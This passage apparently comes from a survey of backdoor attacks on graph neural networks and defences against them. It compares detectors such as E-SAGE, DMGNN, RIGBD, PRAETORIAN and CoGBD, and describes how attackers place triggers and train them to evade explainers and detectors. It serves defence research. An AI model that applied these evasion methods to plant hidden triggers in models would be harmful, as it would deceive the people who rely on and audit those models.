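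## Finding and cutting triggers attached to single nodes

The detectors described so far decide whether to trust a whole graph. Node classification usually involves one large graph, such as OGB-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers. A defender can't discard that graph just because a few hundred nodes carry triggers, but can cut the edges between each trigger and its victim node, leaving the rest of the graph intact.

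The search is also smaller because a two-layer model uses only what lies within two steps of a node. The defender can therefore examine each node's neighbourhood separately. But wrong cuts are harmful because many nodes have few edges. In Cora, a small citation network, a node has about four neighbours on average, so one wrong cut removes about a quarter of them.

### Triggers that look ordinary

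Attacks on single nodes and defences against them have developed in response to each other for several years. Xi's attack, usually called GTA, trains a generator to make each trigger as effective as possible, regardless of how unusual it looks. Linked nodes in most graphs have similar features, so a defence called Prune cuts edges between dissimilar nodes. An attack named UGBA (2023) evades Prune by training triggers to resemble the nodes they attach to. UGBA's triggers still differ from the graph's nodes in general, so a network trained to reconstruct node features reconstructs theirs poorly, and an outlier detector can use this error to find them. DPGBA (2024) trains its generator against such a detector to produce in-distribution triggers, whose nodes resemble ordinary ones.

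Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, measured how often each attack succeeded on Cora:

| Attack | No defence | Prune | Outlier detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 99.0% | 17.6% | 0.04% |
| UGBA | 98.8% | 98.9% | 0.03% |
| DPGBA | 97.7% | 91.8% | 94.3% |

Both filters compare features and ignore what the model does with them, which is what an explainer measures.

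### Cutting the most influential edges

*E-SAGE* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses integrated gradients to score the edges around one node at a time. The E-SAGE defence runs when the model makes a prediction and needs no clean validation data.

1. The defender takes the part of the graph within two steps of the node. If it has more than 300 edges, the defender keeps only five random neighbours of each neighbour, along with the node itself.
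2. Integrated gradients give every remaining edge a score.
3. If the highest score exceeds a threshold β, the defender cuts that edge.
4. The defender scores the remaining edges again and repeats the process until no score exceeds β or the number of cuts reaches a limit.

The defender repeats the cutting because an attack can be redundant. Yuan's group also tested TDGIA, an attack that attaches several harmful subgraphs to a graph without poisoning the model. One round of cutting did not stop it, because the most influential edges made the others look unimportant. Cutting the strongest edge makes the next one easier to detect.

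The threshold depends on the node's degree d, its number of edges:

β = 0.45 + 0.35 / (1 + e^(1.2(d − 3.5)))

The threshold is 0.78 for a node with one edge, 0.57 for four edges and 0.45 for ten or more. When a node has few neighbours, each one naturally matters a lot, so a higher threshold protects the clean ones.

The limit on cuts also depends on a node's degree. As printed, the algorithm allows only one cut for a node with four edges or fewer, so if two of those edges lead to triggers, one trigger stays attached. Yuan's group report that E-SAGE lowered UGBA's success rate even with two or three triggers on a node, but they don't give separate results for low-degree nodes, where the limit matters most.

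The main tests used Cora, the medical citation network PubMed and the image-sharing network Flickr, with results averaged over three GNN designs. GTA's success rate fell from 90–99% to 0.5–4.7%, and UGBA's from 80–98% to 0.1–6.4%. The accuracy figures in the same table appear to count only nodes with triggers, since they are close to zero wherever an undefended attack nearly always succeeds. If so, they are the most impressive part of the results. On Cora under GTA, accuracy rose from 4% to 80%, which would mean that cutting edges usually restored the correct label as well as stopping the model from giving the target label.

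E-SAGE can also lower accuracy when there is no attack. On a clean model, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 77.7% on Cora, though it did not fall on PubMed or Flickr. The defence is also slow. Sampling neighbours reduced its running time on OGB-arxiv from 4.62 to 2.43 seconds, but if that is the time for one node, as seems likely, checking every node in the graph would take almost five days even with sampling.

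E-SAGE should work on in-distribution triggers, because its scores depend on an edge's influence and not on whether the trigger's features look unusual. However, the experiments don't include any triggers of this kind.

### Searching for the smallest change that flips a label

*DMGNN* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) did test in-distribution triggers. Its method uses counterfactual explanations, which are the smallest changes to an input that change the model's prediction. If a trigger has pushed a node into the target class, disconnecting the trigger should push it back, so a search for such changes should find the trigger. The prediction still depends on the trigger even if an attacker disguises the trigger's features.

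The trigger is hard to identify because several small changes can flip the same node's prediction. Suppose a model adds up the evidence for the target label and predicts that label when the total is above zero. A trigger node T contributes +5, three clean neighbours contribute −1 each, and the victim's own features contribute −1. The total is +1, so the model predicts the target label.

| Change | New total |
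|---|---|
| Cut the edge to T | −4 |
| Cut an edge inside the trigger, which weakens T's contribution to +3 | −1 |
| Add edges to two more papers of the victim's true class | −1 |

All three changes restore the true label, and two of them alter only one edge, but only the first disconnects the trigger. Finding a counterfactual is not in itself evidence of a backdoor, because clean nodes have them too. For example, a paper with two neighbours in physics and two in computer science may change class when it loses a single citation.

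DMGNN generates many candidate changes and then chooses among them. To generate them, it randomly switches edges on and off in increasing amounts and trains a network to turn the noisy graph back into one close to the original. This is a diffusion model, the kind of model that many image generators use. The training objective has two parts:

loss = λ × counterfactual loss + distribution loss

The counterfactual loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the original label. It is 3.0 when p is 0.95 and 0.1 when p is 0.10, so training favours graphs that lose their original label. The distribution loss keeps these graphs close to real ones. λ is 0.1 by default.

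The defender doesn't know the target class, so DMGNN tries every class in turn. A pattern that belongs to the real target class should make the model assign nodes from all the other classes to that class, while the typical features of an ordinary class should do this less reliably.

The next step, reverse sampling, starts from random graphs and removes noise from them, favouring subgraphs that the model assigns to the target class with a confidence of at least 0.9. DMGNN then prunes the candidate whose removal makes the model most confident in some other class. In the invented example, DMGNN cuts the edge to T because that changes the total most.

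The tests used Cora, PubMed, Flickr and OGB-arxiv, with triggers on 3% of the training set. The abstract gives a success rate of 5% after the defence, but the full results are better than that:

| Attack | Before | After DMGNN | Largest loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 86–91% | 0.5–1.3% | 1.1 points |
| UGBA | 89–95% | 0.9–1.7% | 2.7 points |
| DPGBA | 90–96% | 1.3–2.5% | 3.4 points |

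Sui's group also removed parts of the method to test what each contributed. Without the counterfactual loss, the DPGBA attack still succeeded 72% of the time on OGB-arxiv. Without reverse sampling, the attack success rate fell sharply, but accuracy on PubMed was more than 20% lower than with the full method. This fits the problem of multiple counterfactuals, where an unselective search finds much clean structure along with the triggers, and pruning all of it damages the model.

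DMGNN probably prunes test nodes as well as training data, although the description of the method doesn't make this clear. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues removed every DPGBA trigger from the Cora training set, the resulting model still gave the target label to 35% of triggered test nodes, compared with 14% for random guessing. The trigger imitates the target class's normal surroundings, so it partly works even on a clean model. With DMGNN, the rate for the same attack and graph is 1.4%, which is hard to explain if the defence cleans only the training data. A defender who applied it only before training should expect a worse result.

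### Rebuilding the trigger and unlearning it

Sometimes a defender has a trained model from an unknown source but none of its training data. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) designed GCleaner for this case in *No Matter What You Do*. The defender has no poisoned nodes to find, so GCleaner builds a substitute for the trigger and trains the model to ignore it. The researchers tested it only on graph classification and left single nodes to future work.

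GCleaner relies on the fact that a strong trigger makes different graphs look alike to the model. In backdoored models, the average similarity between the outputs for different graphs was 0.42–0.50 without the trigger and 0.79–0.91 with it. In a clean model, adding the trigger raised similarity only from 0.37 to 0.42. The defence proceeds as follows:

1. GNNExplainer ranks the nodes of each clean graph by importance.
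2. A small generator network produces a subgraph, which replaces the least important nodes.
3. The defender trains the generator until graphs that contain its subgraph get very similar outputs.
4. The defender makes a copy of the model, fine-tunes it on the clean graphs and freezes it as a teacher.
5. The defender retrains the original model to give the same output for a graph with and without the rebuilt trigger, while matching the teacher on clean graphs. A further penalty compares heat maps of where the model's evidence lies in the two versions.

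Placing the subgraph on unimportant nodes makes the generator's task harder, because the subgraph has to outweigh the evidence still in the graph, as a real trigger does. If the subgraph replaced the most important nodes, the prediction might change simply because the graph had lost its real evidence.

The printed formula for step 3 has the wrong sign and would make the outputs less similar. The program presumably uses the right one.

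Using clean data equal to 3% of the dataset, GCleaner reduced the success rates of four attacks from 77–100% to 0–6.9%, while accuracy fell by at most 2.7 percentage points. The abstract's claim of a 10% attack success rate with only 1% clean data comes from a separate experiment, in which the rate stayed below 10% on all four datasets. In the AIDS dataset, 1% is 20 molecules.

Another GCleaner experiment tests whether the explainer is necessary by placing the generated subgraph on random nodes instead. The table gives averages over the four attacks on the AIDS dataset. Similarity measures how closely the rebuilt trigger's effect on the model matches the real trigger's.

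| Placement | Similarity to the real trigger | Attack success after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.71 | 20.7% |
| GNNExplainer | 0.64 | 4.9% |
| PGExplainer | 0.64 | 5.6% |
| SubgraphX | 0.65 | 4.3% |

Using an explainer clearly helps, and it makes little difference which one, but it is less clear why. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues argue that random placement tends to find an accidental weakness of the model instead of the backdoor, but by their own measure the randomly placed triggers were closer to the real ones than those placed with an explainer. They also didn't try any other simple rule, such as replacing the nodes with the fewest edges, which might work as well as an explainer.

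Another experiment suggests that GCleaner can work without recovering the real trigger. When GCleaner used graphs of scientists' collaborations to repair models trained on the AIDS molecule dataset, attack success fell to 9–13%, though accuracy dropped to 88–92%. Part of the benefit may come from making the model less sensitive to small foreign subgraphs of any kind.

The paper also compares GCleaner with the detectors from earlier sections. After Jiang and Li's method filtered the AIDS training set, a new model trained on the remaining graphs still had attack success rates of 17–52%. The rates were 9–32% after XGBD and 2–7% after GCleaner, even though the detectors used the whole training set and GCleaner has no access to it. The detectors found most of the poisoned graphs, but the new model could still learn the backdoor from the few that remained.

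### Dropping edges at random

Zhang and Lin's group, who measured the filters on Cora, developed RIGBD, a defence that doesn't use an explainer. They began with a simple test, cutting each of a node's edges in turn and measuring how much the prediction changed. This works when a single edge connects the trigger to the node. When there are two, cutting either one leaves the other in place, and on OGB-arxiv most trigger edges then looked no different from clean ones. The test is also slow on dense graphs.

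RIGBD instead drops each edge with probability 0.5, repeats this 20 times and adds up how far each node's prediction moves from the original, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (how much two probability distributions differ). A single trigger edge is dropped in about ten of the 20 rounds, two are dropped together in about five, and three in two or three, so the signal weakens with more trigger edges but doesn't vanish.

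Clean nodes also lose edges, which could cause false alarms. RIGBD reduces this risk by testing with a version of the model that ignores a node's own features. If the model used those features, dropping neighbours would give them more weight and shift the prediction even for a clean node. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that, with this version, random dropping on average leaves a layer's output for a clean node unchanged before the final nonlinear step. The output can still change in any single round, and their bound on this change is weakest for nodes with few neighbours.

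The defender ranks the nodes by how much their predictions changed and takes the top node's label as the target label. The defender then goes down the list, flagging nodes until two in a row have labels other than the target. The final model trains normally on the unflagged nodes, but on the flagged ones it learns not to predict the target label.

Much of RIGBD's protection comes from this last step, training against the target label on the detected nodes. In one test with very little dropping (two rounds at a probability of 0.1), RIGBD found only 17% of the poisoned nodes. Removing those nodes and training normally left the attack success rate at about 80%, while training against the target label on them reduced it to 1.9%. A detector can therefore miss most of the triggers and still find enough for the model to unlearn them. With the default settings, the success rate was at most 0.34%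 for GTA, UGBA and DPGBA on six graphs.

RIGBD resembles a crude explanation method because it measures the effect of removing random groups of edges. It does not optimise a mask, so its results do not depend on a mask's starting values, size penalties and cut-offs. However, this also means that it identifies victim nodes without showing which edges connect the trigger.

### Looking inside the trigger as well

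A trigger with many redundant connections can weaken any test based on deletion. Yang and colleagues address this with PRAETORIAN, a defence from May 2026 that gives each node two scores.

To measure a node's external influence, the defender hides its features, runs the model again and measures how much the predictions for its neighbours change. To measure internal correlation, the defender trains a second network to reconstruct a node's hidden features from its surroundings. Trigger nodes follow a repeated pattern, so the network reconstructs them unusually well. Using both scores helps because an attacker can change a prediction with a few powerful nodes, which have high external influence, or spread the effect over several nodes that work together, which tends to produce high internal correlation.

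The experiments support this division. The table shows attack success on OGB-arxiv after the defence:

| Attack | External influence only | Internal correlation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 0.01% | 95.99% | 0.00% |
| UGBA | 99.06% | 0.16% | 0.05% |
| DPGBA | 92.65% | 0.02% | 0.00% |

DPGBA evades the deletion test by linking its trigger nodes tightly to one another. When the defender hides one, the others still produce the target label. Jiang and Li's score has the same weakness when a trigger appears twice.

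Across four graphs and four attacks, PRAETORIAN found 91% of the trigger nodes with 99% precision, and the average attack success rate after the defense was 0.55%. Like RIGBD, it depends on unlearning. When Yang's group removed the detected nodes and retrained the model without unlearning, the average success rate was 66%.

The group also designed attacks against its own defence, PRAETORIAN. One adds random noise to the features of the trigger nodes and spreads the attack over many victims. It succeeded at least 80% of the time only with 80 or more victims or a large trigger, and clean accuracy then fell by at least 10%, which a defender would probably notice. Among the attacks that kept accuracy high, the most successful used a single trigger node per victim, which leaves no internal pattern. It also chose victims that already belonged to the target class, so hiding the trigger barely changed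 their predictions. With ten victims on Cora, PRAETORIAN found only about a quarter of the trigger nodes, and 18% of attacks succeeded. Evading detection this way made the attack much less reliable. Without any defence, it succeeded only 54% of the time, compared with over 90% for ordinary DPGBA.

### One defence, four sets of results

Only DMGNN's experiments compare an explanation-based method for nodes directly with RIGBD or PRAETORIAN. There RIGBD left success rates of 5.5–12.8%, compared with 0.5–2.5% for DMGNN. But RIGBD's results vary enormously between papers. The table shows DPGBA's success rate against it in four of them:

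| Graph | Zhang, Lin and colleagues | Sui and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.01% | 12.3% | 75.5% | 12.4% |
| PubMed | 0.03% | 11.8% | 95.9% | 1.6% |
| Flickr | 0.00% | 12.8% | 85.7% | 9.8% |
| OGB-arxiv | 0.00% | 11.4% | 61.5% | 0.02% |

Yang's group suggest that RIGBD fails when there are few victims. They used ten on Cora, while RIGBD's designers used 40. In a test with UGBA, reducing the victims from 40 to ten and changing one other attack setting raised the success rate from 0.4% to 92%. The number of victims can't explain the results on Flickr and OGB-arxiv, where both groups used 160 and 565 respectively.

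Redundant edges may explain some of the rest. In Yang's experiments on OGB-arxiv, DPGBA learned to connect its trigger to the victim by three edges, and random dropping removes all three in only one round out of eight. Having few victims on Cora and extra edges on OGB-arxiv would both make RIGBD's task harder, but neither is known to cause the 86-point gap on Flickr.

Given differences this large, DMGNN's lead of about ten points over RIGBD on DPGBA is weak evidence that the counterfactual search is better. Sui's group ran the comparison themselves, and their version of RIGBD did much worse than the original. A convincing test would run E-SAGE, DMGNN, RIGBD and PRAETORIAN on the same poisoned graphs and vary the number of victims and the number of connecting edges separately.

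### Triggers with no edge to cut

Some attacks leave the graph's structure unchanged. SPEAR, a recent one, changes only the victim node's features, about 29 of the 1,433 in Cora and 5 of the 128 in OGB-arxiv. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (May 2026) reports that SPEAR still succeeded against RIGBD 62% of the time on Cora and 90–100% on three larger graphs. The trigger isn't attached by an edge, so dropping edges around a poisoned node changes its prediction no more than it would for a clean node.

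The same paper introduces a defence, CoGBD, based on homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to resemble each other. Changing a node's features or attaching a foreign subgraph usually makes the node less like its neighbours. CoGBD trains a network to reconstruct each node's features, the combined features of its neighbours, and the match between the two. It flags the 3% of nodes with the largest errors, cuts the edges of suspected trigger nodes and trains the model not to predict the labels of suspected victims. CoGBD reduced SPEAR's success rate to 7.3% on PubMed and to zero on the other three graphs.

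According to the paper's theorem, any effective attack lowers the average similarity between victims and their neighbours, but the size of the drop varies widely. Under SPEAR, similarity was 0.81 for clean nodes and 0.09 for victims on OGB-arxiv, but 0.32 and 0.31 on Flickr. CoGBD still stopped the attack on Flickr, so it must have used more than this difference. An attacker might narrow the gap on other datasets too by adjusting the changed features to suit each victim's neighbours.

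Flagging a fixed 3% of nodes also produces many false alarms. The training part of OGB-arxiv has about 135,000 nodes, so CoGBD flags roughly 4,000 of them, while SPEAR poisons 565. Even if CoGBD finds every poisoned node, at least 86% of the flagged nodes are clean. CoGBD compensates for this by giving less weight to nodes with smaller errors, and accuracy hardly drops. But the list would be of little use to an investigator trying to identify which nodes an attacker has altered.

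E-SAGE and DMGNN both act on edges, so neither can remove a trigger made of a node's own features, and neither paper tests such an attack. A defender could instead use an explainer to score features, then hide the highest-scoring ones to see whether the prediction changes. But a clean node's own features are often the best evidence for its class, so a large change after hiding features would be much weaker evidence of a trigger than a large change after removing an edge. XGBD's results are also discouraging, because they were erratic against feature-changing attacks and success depended on which explainer Yu and colleagues used. The experiments on PRAETORIAN and CoGBD include no explanation-based defence for comparison.

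Clean-label attacks on nodes are also untested, and they should affect the two explanation-based defences differently. If DMGNN searches a training set in which every victim already belongs to the target class, removing a trigger does not restore a different label, so the counterfactual search cannot find the trigger. E-SAGE examines nodes at prediction time, when the attacker needs the trigger to make the model misclassify a node. The edge that causes the error should still get a high score, whatever labels the attacker used in training.

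## Using an explainer to choose where the trigger goes

Attackers can use explainers too. Zhang's original attack on graph classification places the trigger on randomly chosen nodes, some of which may strongly affect the prediction. With an explainer, an attacker can instead pick nodes that have little effect, hoping that a defender will overlook the trigger there.

### Ranking nodes before planting the trigger

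Xu, Xue and Picek (2021) introduced the use of an explainer to place the trigger in *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*. The attacker trains a model on clean data, runs GNNExplainer on each graph to be poisoned and ranks the nodes by importance. The trigger then replaces the edges among the lowest-ranked nodes (least-important placement) or the highest-ranked ones (most-important placement). The rest of the attack works as in Zhang's. Papers abbreviate least-important placement as LIA, LIAS or LIN, and most-important placement as MIA, MIAS or ExA.

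Xu's group argue that random placement will probably hit a part of the graph that the model relies on, which would make the trigger easy to detect. They don't say what detection method the defender would use. Choosing the position took them about 0.65 seconds per molecule, and an attacker needs explanations only for the graphs that receive a trigger. At a poisoning rate of 5%, that is about 145 of the roughly 2,900 graphs in their molecule training set. A defender who filters the set with an explainer has to explain all of them.

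### Choosing features with GraphLIME

For node classification, Xu and colleagues designed a trigger made of node features and used a different explainer, GraphLIME, to choose which features to change. GraphLIME explains the prediction for one node by comparing the nodes around it. A feature is important if nodes that are alike in that feature also get similar predictions. If K(k) is a table of how similar each pair of nodes is in feature k, and L is the same table for the predictions, GraphLIME looks for weights α(k) ≥ 0 that minimise

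½ ‖L − Σ α(k) K(k)‖² + λ Σ α(k)

The first term is small when the weighted features reproduce the pattern of predictions. The second term penalizes the total weight, which pushes the weights of irrelevant and redundant features to exactly zero. This feature selection method is called HSIC Lasso.

In Cora, each feature records whether a paper contains one of 1,433 words. Xu's trigger sets 10% of the features, about 143, to 1. The average Cora paper contains only about 18 of the words, so a defender could probably find these triggers by counting words, wherever the attacker put them.

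### Success rates in 2021

The graph classification tests used Mutagenicity (4,337 molecules), with triggers of about 6 nodes, and facebook_ct1 (995 networks of Facebook users), with triggers of about 19 nodes. The table shows the attack success rate for each placement, with the drop in clean accuracy in brackets, in percentage points.

| Model and data | Random | Most important | Least important |
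|---|---|---|---|
| GIN, Mutagenicity | 98.24% (2.80) | 93.66% (1.66) | 97.69% (2.65) |
| GIN, facebook_ct1 | 100% (3.93) | 95.35% (3.32) | 100% (0.52) |
| GraphSAGE, Mutagenicity | 79.73% (1.03) | 73.55% (0.58) | 82.24% (0.65) |
| GraphSAGE, facebook_ct1 | 64.23% (2.27) | 67.22% (2.64) | 69.57% (2.85) |
| GAT, Cora | 86.01% (2.23) | 84.11% (0.66) | 84.22% (1.95) |
| GAT, CiteSeer | 96.35% (1.72) | 95.28% (1.39) | 96.26% (1.72) |

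Placing the trigger in the least important positions worked about as well as placing it at random, so an attacker loses little by choosing them. The least important positions also beat the most important ones in all six rows, although some of the gaps are tiny. The gap on Cora is 0.11 points, or about two test nodes, and Xu's group report no repeated runs.

The way GraphLIME weights words may explain why placement hardly mattered for features. It gives zero weight to any word that no paper in the neighbourhood contains, because such a word cannot account for differences in predictions. This is probably true of most of the 1,433 words, so hundreds tie for least important. Many of the 143 "most important" words may also have zero weight, in which case the two placements differ in only a few words.

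The gap of four to nine points for molecules is more surprising, because most-important placement wipes out the evidence for a graph's true class, which ought to make the graph easier to misclassify. Xu's group suspect that losing this evidence makes it harder for the model to tell the classes apart and leaves it less capacity for the trigger. Another possibility is that a model trained on such graphs never has to learn to let the trigger override strong evidence. If the explainer misses some of the evidence in a test graph, the trigger may be too weak to outweigh it.

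Xu's group conclude that least-important placement lowers the chance of detection, but they did not run a detector.

### Importance before and after training

This conclusion may not hold, because the attacker ranks the nodes with a clean model, whereas the defender explains a model trained on the poisoned data. That training teaches the model to respond to the trigger, so nodes that were least important in the clean model may become the most important.

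Suppose an attacker finds four atoms in a molecule that hardly affect a clean model's prediction, and plants the trigger on them. The table shows invented probabilities, each for the class that the model predicts for the full graph.

| Model | Input | Full graph | Four atoms deleted | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Original molecule | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Clean | Molecule with trigger | 0.88 | 0.89 | −0.01 |
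| Backdoored | Molecule with trigger | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.85 |

The last two rows use the same input with different models. The clean model still predicts the true class, and the four atoms have almost no effect on its prediction. The backdoored model predicts the target label because of those atoms. An explainer run on the backdoored model should therefore highlight exactly the atoms that the attacker chose because they were unimportant.

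The better XGBD's helper model learns the backdoor, the more important the trigger becomes to that model, which helps the defender. Placing a trigger in the least important part of a graph would hide it from an explainer that is run on a clean model, but a defender who has a trustworthy clean model could use that model instead.

### Measuring the change

Xu, Abad and Picek measured this shift for feature triggers in *Rethinking the Trigger-injecting Position in Graph Backdoor Attack* (2023). They used GNNExplainer instead of GraphLIME, changed 5% of the features instead of 10%, and averaged ten runs.

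| Data and model | Most important | Least important |
|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 90.08% | 98.65% |
| Cora, GAT | 97.91% | 99.89% |
| CiteSeer, GCN | 97.70% | 98.96% |
| CiteSeer, GAT | 98.54% | 99.88% |

Least-important placement again did better, by 8.6 points with GCN on Cora and by 1.3 to 2.0 points elsewhere. The standard deviations are all below 0.3 points, so these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

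To explain the results, the group ran GNNExplainer a second time, on the backdoored model and nodes with the trigger. If the trigger has n features, they took the n features that GNNExplainer now ranked highest and counted how many belonged to the trigger:

recall score = trigger features among the top n / n

On Cora, n is about 72. If 60 of the 72 highest-ranked words belong to the trigger, the score is 0.83. Choosing 72 words at random would give about 0.05.

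Most nodes scored above 0.5 under both placements. For least-important placement, this is direct evidence that the features' importance changed during training, because the clean model had ranked the same features lowest. Scores were also generally much higher for nodes where the attack succeeded than for those where it failed.

High scores mean less under most-important placement, because the trigger sits on features that already supported the node's true class. With GCN on Cora, even nodes that kept their original label had high scores. The researchers suspected that the backdoored model was still using these features as evidence for the true class, and tested this by doubling the length of both feature lists. The added features were important to the clean model but carried no trigger. If the backdoored model relied only on the trigger, it would not use the added features, and the score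 should fall by about half. The score halved for successful attacks but stayed high for failed ones, which fits the researchers' explanation.

The random baseline of 0.05 may be too low. If the trigger sets words to 1, as in the 2021 attack, a triggered Cora node contains 72 trigger words and about 18 of its own. An explainer that ranked present words above absent ones would put at least 54 trigger words in its top 72, scoring at least 0.75 even if the model had learned nothing about the trigger. The low scores of many failed attacks are evidence against this possibility, since those nodes contain the same kind of trigger. A better check would be to run GNNExplainer on the same triggered nodes with the clean model. If the scores were high there too, they would reflect the unusual input rather than the backdoor.

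The experiments also cover only node features. The group left subgraph triggers, which most explanation-based detectors look for, to future work.

### Do detectors miss these triggers?

Downer and colleagues ran the missing test on whole graphs, with 159 attack configurations that put random triggers on the least important nodes. The table compares the F1 scores of their detector, which combines seven measurements, with those of XGBD. Downer's scores use the number of votes that worked best in each case.

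| Dataset | Downer, random | Downer, least important | XGBD, random | XGBD, least important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.809 | 0.797 | 0.608 | 0.741 |
| MUTAG | 0.911 | 0.817 | 0.789 | 0.733 |
| AIDS | 0.815 | 0.826 | 0.708 | 0.811 |
| PROTEINS | 0.908 | 0.798 | 0.631 | 0.706 |
| DBLP | 0.756 | 0.784 | 0.347 | 0.661 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 0.704 | 0.764 | 0.566 | 0.604 |
| IMDB-MULTI | 0.883 | 0.897 | 0.705 | 0.867 |

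Least-important placement made almost no difference to Downer's detector on average, but the detector did considerably worse on MUTAG and PROTEINS and slightly better on the other four datasets. This placement may therefore help an attacker on some data. XGBD did better against least-important placement on five of the six datasets, and Jiang and Li's score also did slightly better on average.

XGBD's results are better evidence than Downer's of whether placing triggers in the least important positions hides them from explainers. Downer's detector also uses node degrees, so it could detect some triggers by their shape alone. XGBD relies on the explanation, so its scores should have fallen if this placement hid the triggers.

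Downer's group conclude that placement alone can't hide a trigger that still has a random, artificial shape. That is probably part of the reason for the higher detection scores with least-important placement, but the strength of the attacks matters too. In a separate comparison by the same group, at a poisoning rate of 20%, least-important placement succeeded 82% of the time and random placement 66%. A model that has learned a trigger more firmly should depend on it more visibly. The two sets of attacks may also differ in other ways, such as trigger size, so the higher scores don't prove that least-important placement is easier to detect.

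Deleting the trigger might be a less effective defense against most-important placement than against least-important placement. Least-important placement leaves the evidence for the graph's true class intact, so the trigger has to outweigh it, and once a defender deletes the trigger, this evidence pushes the prediction back to the true class. Most-important placement destroys much of the evidence, so deleting the trigger may leave a graph that doesn't clearly support any class.

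Guan and colleagues tested XGBD against most-important placement but not against the variant that is supposed to evade detection. Their results suggest that most-important placement can be the harder one to detect, but the evidence is weak. On MUTAG, XGBD's AUC with GNNExplainer was 0.93 for random placement and 0.80 for most-important placement. With PGExplainer, the values were 0.93 and 0.81, and with SubgraphX the gap was smaller. However, the AUC varied by as much as 0.12 between runs, and on AIDS the differences were small or reversed. Running one detector on both variants, with triggers of the same size and similar success rates, would settle the question.

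### Later attacks that use explainers

Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks*, also use GNNExplainer to place feature triggers, but they choose the most important features. For whole graphs, they pick nodes at random, arguing that triggers on important nodes are easy to detect. Their attack on single nodes succeeded at least 95.9% of the time, but it also removes some of the node's edges, so it is unclear how much the placement contributed. They tested the attack against two defences, neither of which uses an explainer.

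They also repeated the 2021 feature attack, with much worse results:

| Data | Attack success, 2021 paper | Attack success, Dong's group |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 84–86% | 74–84% |
| CiteSeer | 95–96% | 40–52% |

In two of the three models on Cora, clean accuracy fell by about 20 points, compared with at most 2.2 in the original. A lower poisoning rate could explain some of the lower success, but not the loss of clean accuracy. The 2021 paper poisoned 15% of the training nodes, while Dong's attacker had access to 5% of all nodes, which would be about 6% of the training set if it contained 80% of all nodes. These differences between set-ups are far larger than the differences between placements, so the original success rates are a poor guide to how well the attack works elsewhere.

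The clearest recent evidence on which nodes are important to a backdoored model comes from Zhang, Ma and Dai (2026), in *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*. They studied clean-label attacks on single nodes, where the attacker cannot change any labels. They took the three nodes around a poisoned node that were most important to the backdoored model and measured what share belonged to the trigger. The table compares this share with the attack success rate on Cora.

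| Attack, without label changes | Trigger's share of the top three | Attack success (GCN) |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and Picek's random subgraphs | 12.3% | 18.2% |
| GTA | 21.0% | 32.5% |
| DPGBA | 33.8% | 59.6% |
| UGBA | 42.4% | 68.3% |

The more important the trigger was to the backdoored model, the better the attack worked. When labels stay correct, the model can fit the training data with little reliance on the trigger, so an explainer run on that data would mostly return clean nodes. But the triggers it missed would often be ones the model had barely learned. The 2021 feature attack did no better when labels had to stay correct, succeeding only 27% to 32% of the time across four graphs.

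Four attacks are not many, and they differ in much more than importance. Zhang, Ma and Dai also prove an upper limit on the probability of a successful attack, which rises with the trigger's share of the important nodes. If γ is this share, the limit is

2d × exp(−deg × (1 − γ)² × D² / (2d × S²))

where d is the number of features, deg is the node's number of neighbours, D is the distance between the average features of the two classes, and S is the largest feature value.

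The formula is of little practical use on a graph like Cora. Cora's features are never negative, so D² can be at most d × S², and the exponent can't go below −deg/2. For a node with four neighbours and 1,433 features, the limit is therefore at least 2,866 × e⁻², or about 388. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the theorem doesn't rule out a successful attack on such a node, however unimportant the trigger is, and the measurements are better evidence for the link than the proof.

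Zhang, Ma and Dai then took the opposite approach to least-important placement, designing an attack that trains triggers to be more important to the model than the clean nodes around them. It succeeded 97% to 99% of the time on Cora, still without changing labels. On OGB-arxiv, it succeeded 93% of the time against RIGBD, the defence that drops edges at random, and 80% of the time against a defence that discourages the model from relying too heavily on particular nodes. The main experiments include no defence that, like E-SAGE, uses an explainer to find and cut the trigger's edges. That would be an obvious test, because these triggers are trained to have the property E-SAGE looks for.

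## Triggers trained to escape the explainer

Placing a trigger in the least important part of a graph hides it poorly, because the attacker chooses that part using a clean model, and training on the poisoned data then makes it important. An attacker who knows that the defender will use an explainer can instead run that explainer on a backdoored model and train the trigger to evade it. This is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence.

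A detector needs this kind of test because its inventors publish how it works. Most of the attacks in the earlier experiments are older than the detectors, so the results show how often a defender would catch an attacker who wasn't trying to evade that particular detector. Anyone who can run the detector can test triggers on it privately and use only the ones that pass. Downer and colleagues therefore assume an attacker who fully understands their method, reasoning that a defence that survives this attacker will do even better against less informed ones.

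### Hiding edges from a simulated explainer

The technique comes from attacks on ordinary models without a backdoor. In these attacks, someone adds a few edges to one node while the model is in use, to make the model give that node a chosen wrong label. An inspector who runs GNNExplainer on the node has a fair chance of finding the added edges near the top of the list, since they caused the error. Fan, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Jointly Attacking Graph Neural Network and its Explanations*, looked for edges that change the label without ranking high. Their attack, GEAttack, minimises

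−log P(chosen label | changed graph) + λ × Σ m(e)

where the sum runs over edges that the clean graph lacks, and m(e) is the mask value that GNNExplainer would give to edge e. The attacker gets these values by simulating the explainer's own gradient descent. The constant λ sets how much evasion matters compared with changing the label.

The table shows how highly the explainer ranked the added edges, measured by NDCG. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the added edges are nearer the top of the ranking. FGA-T and Nettack are attacks that are not designed to evade the explainer.

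| Graph and explainer | Random edges | FGA-T | Nettack | GEAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GNNExplainer | 0.342 | 0.434 | 0.365 | 0.356 |
| CiteSeer, GNNExplainer | 0.392 | 0.466 | 0.385 | 0.361 |
| ACM, GNNExplainer | 0.367 | 0.382 | 0.469 | 0.244 |
| CiteSeer, PGExplainer | 0.149 | 0.229 | 0.231 | 0.165 |

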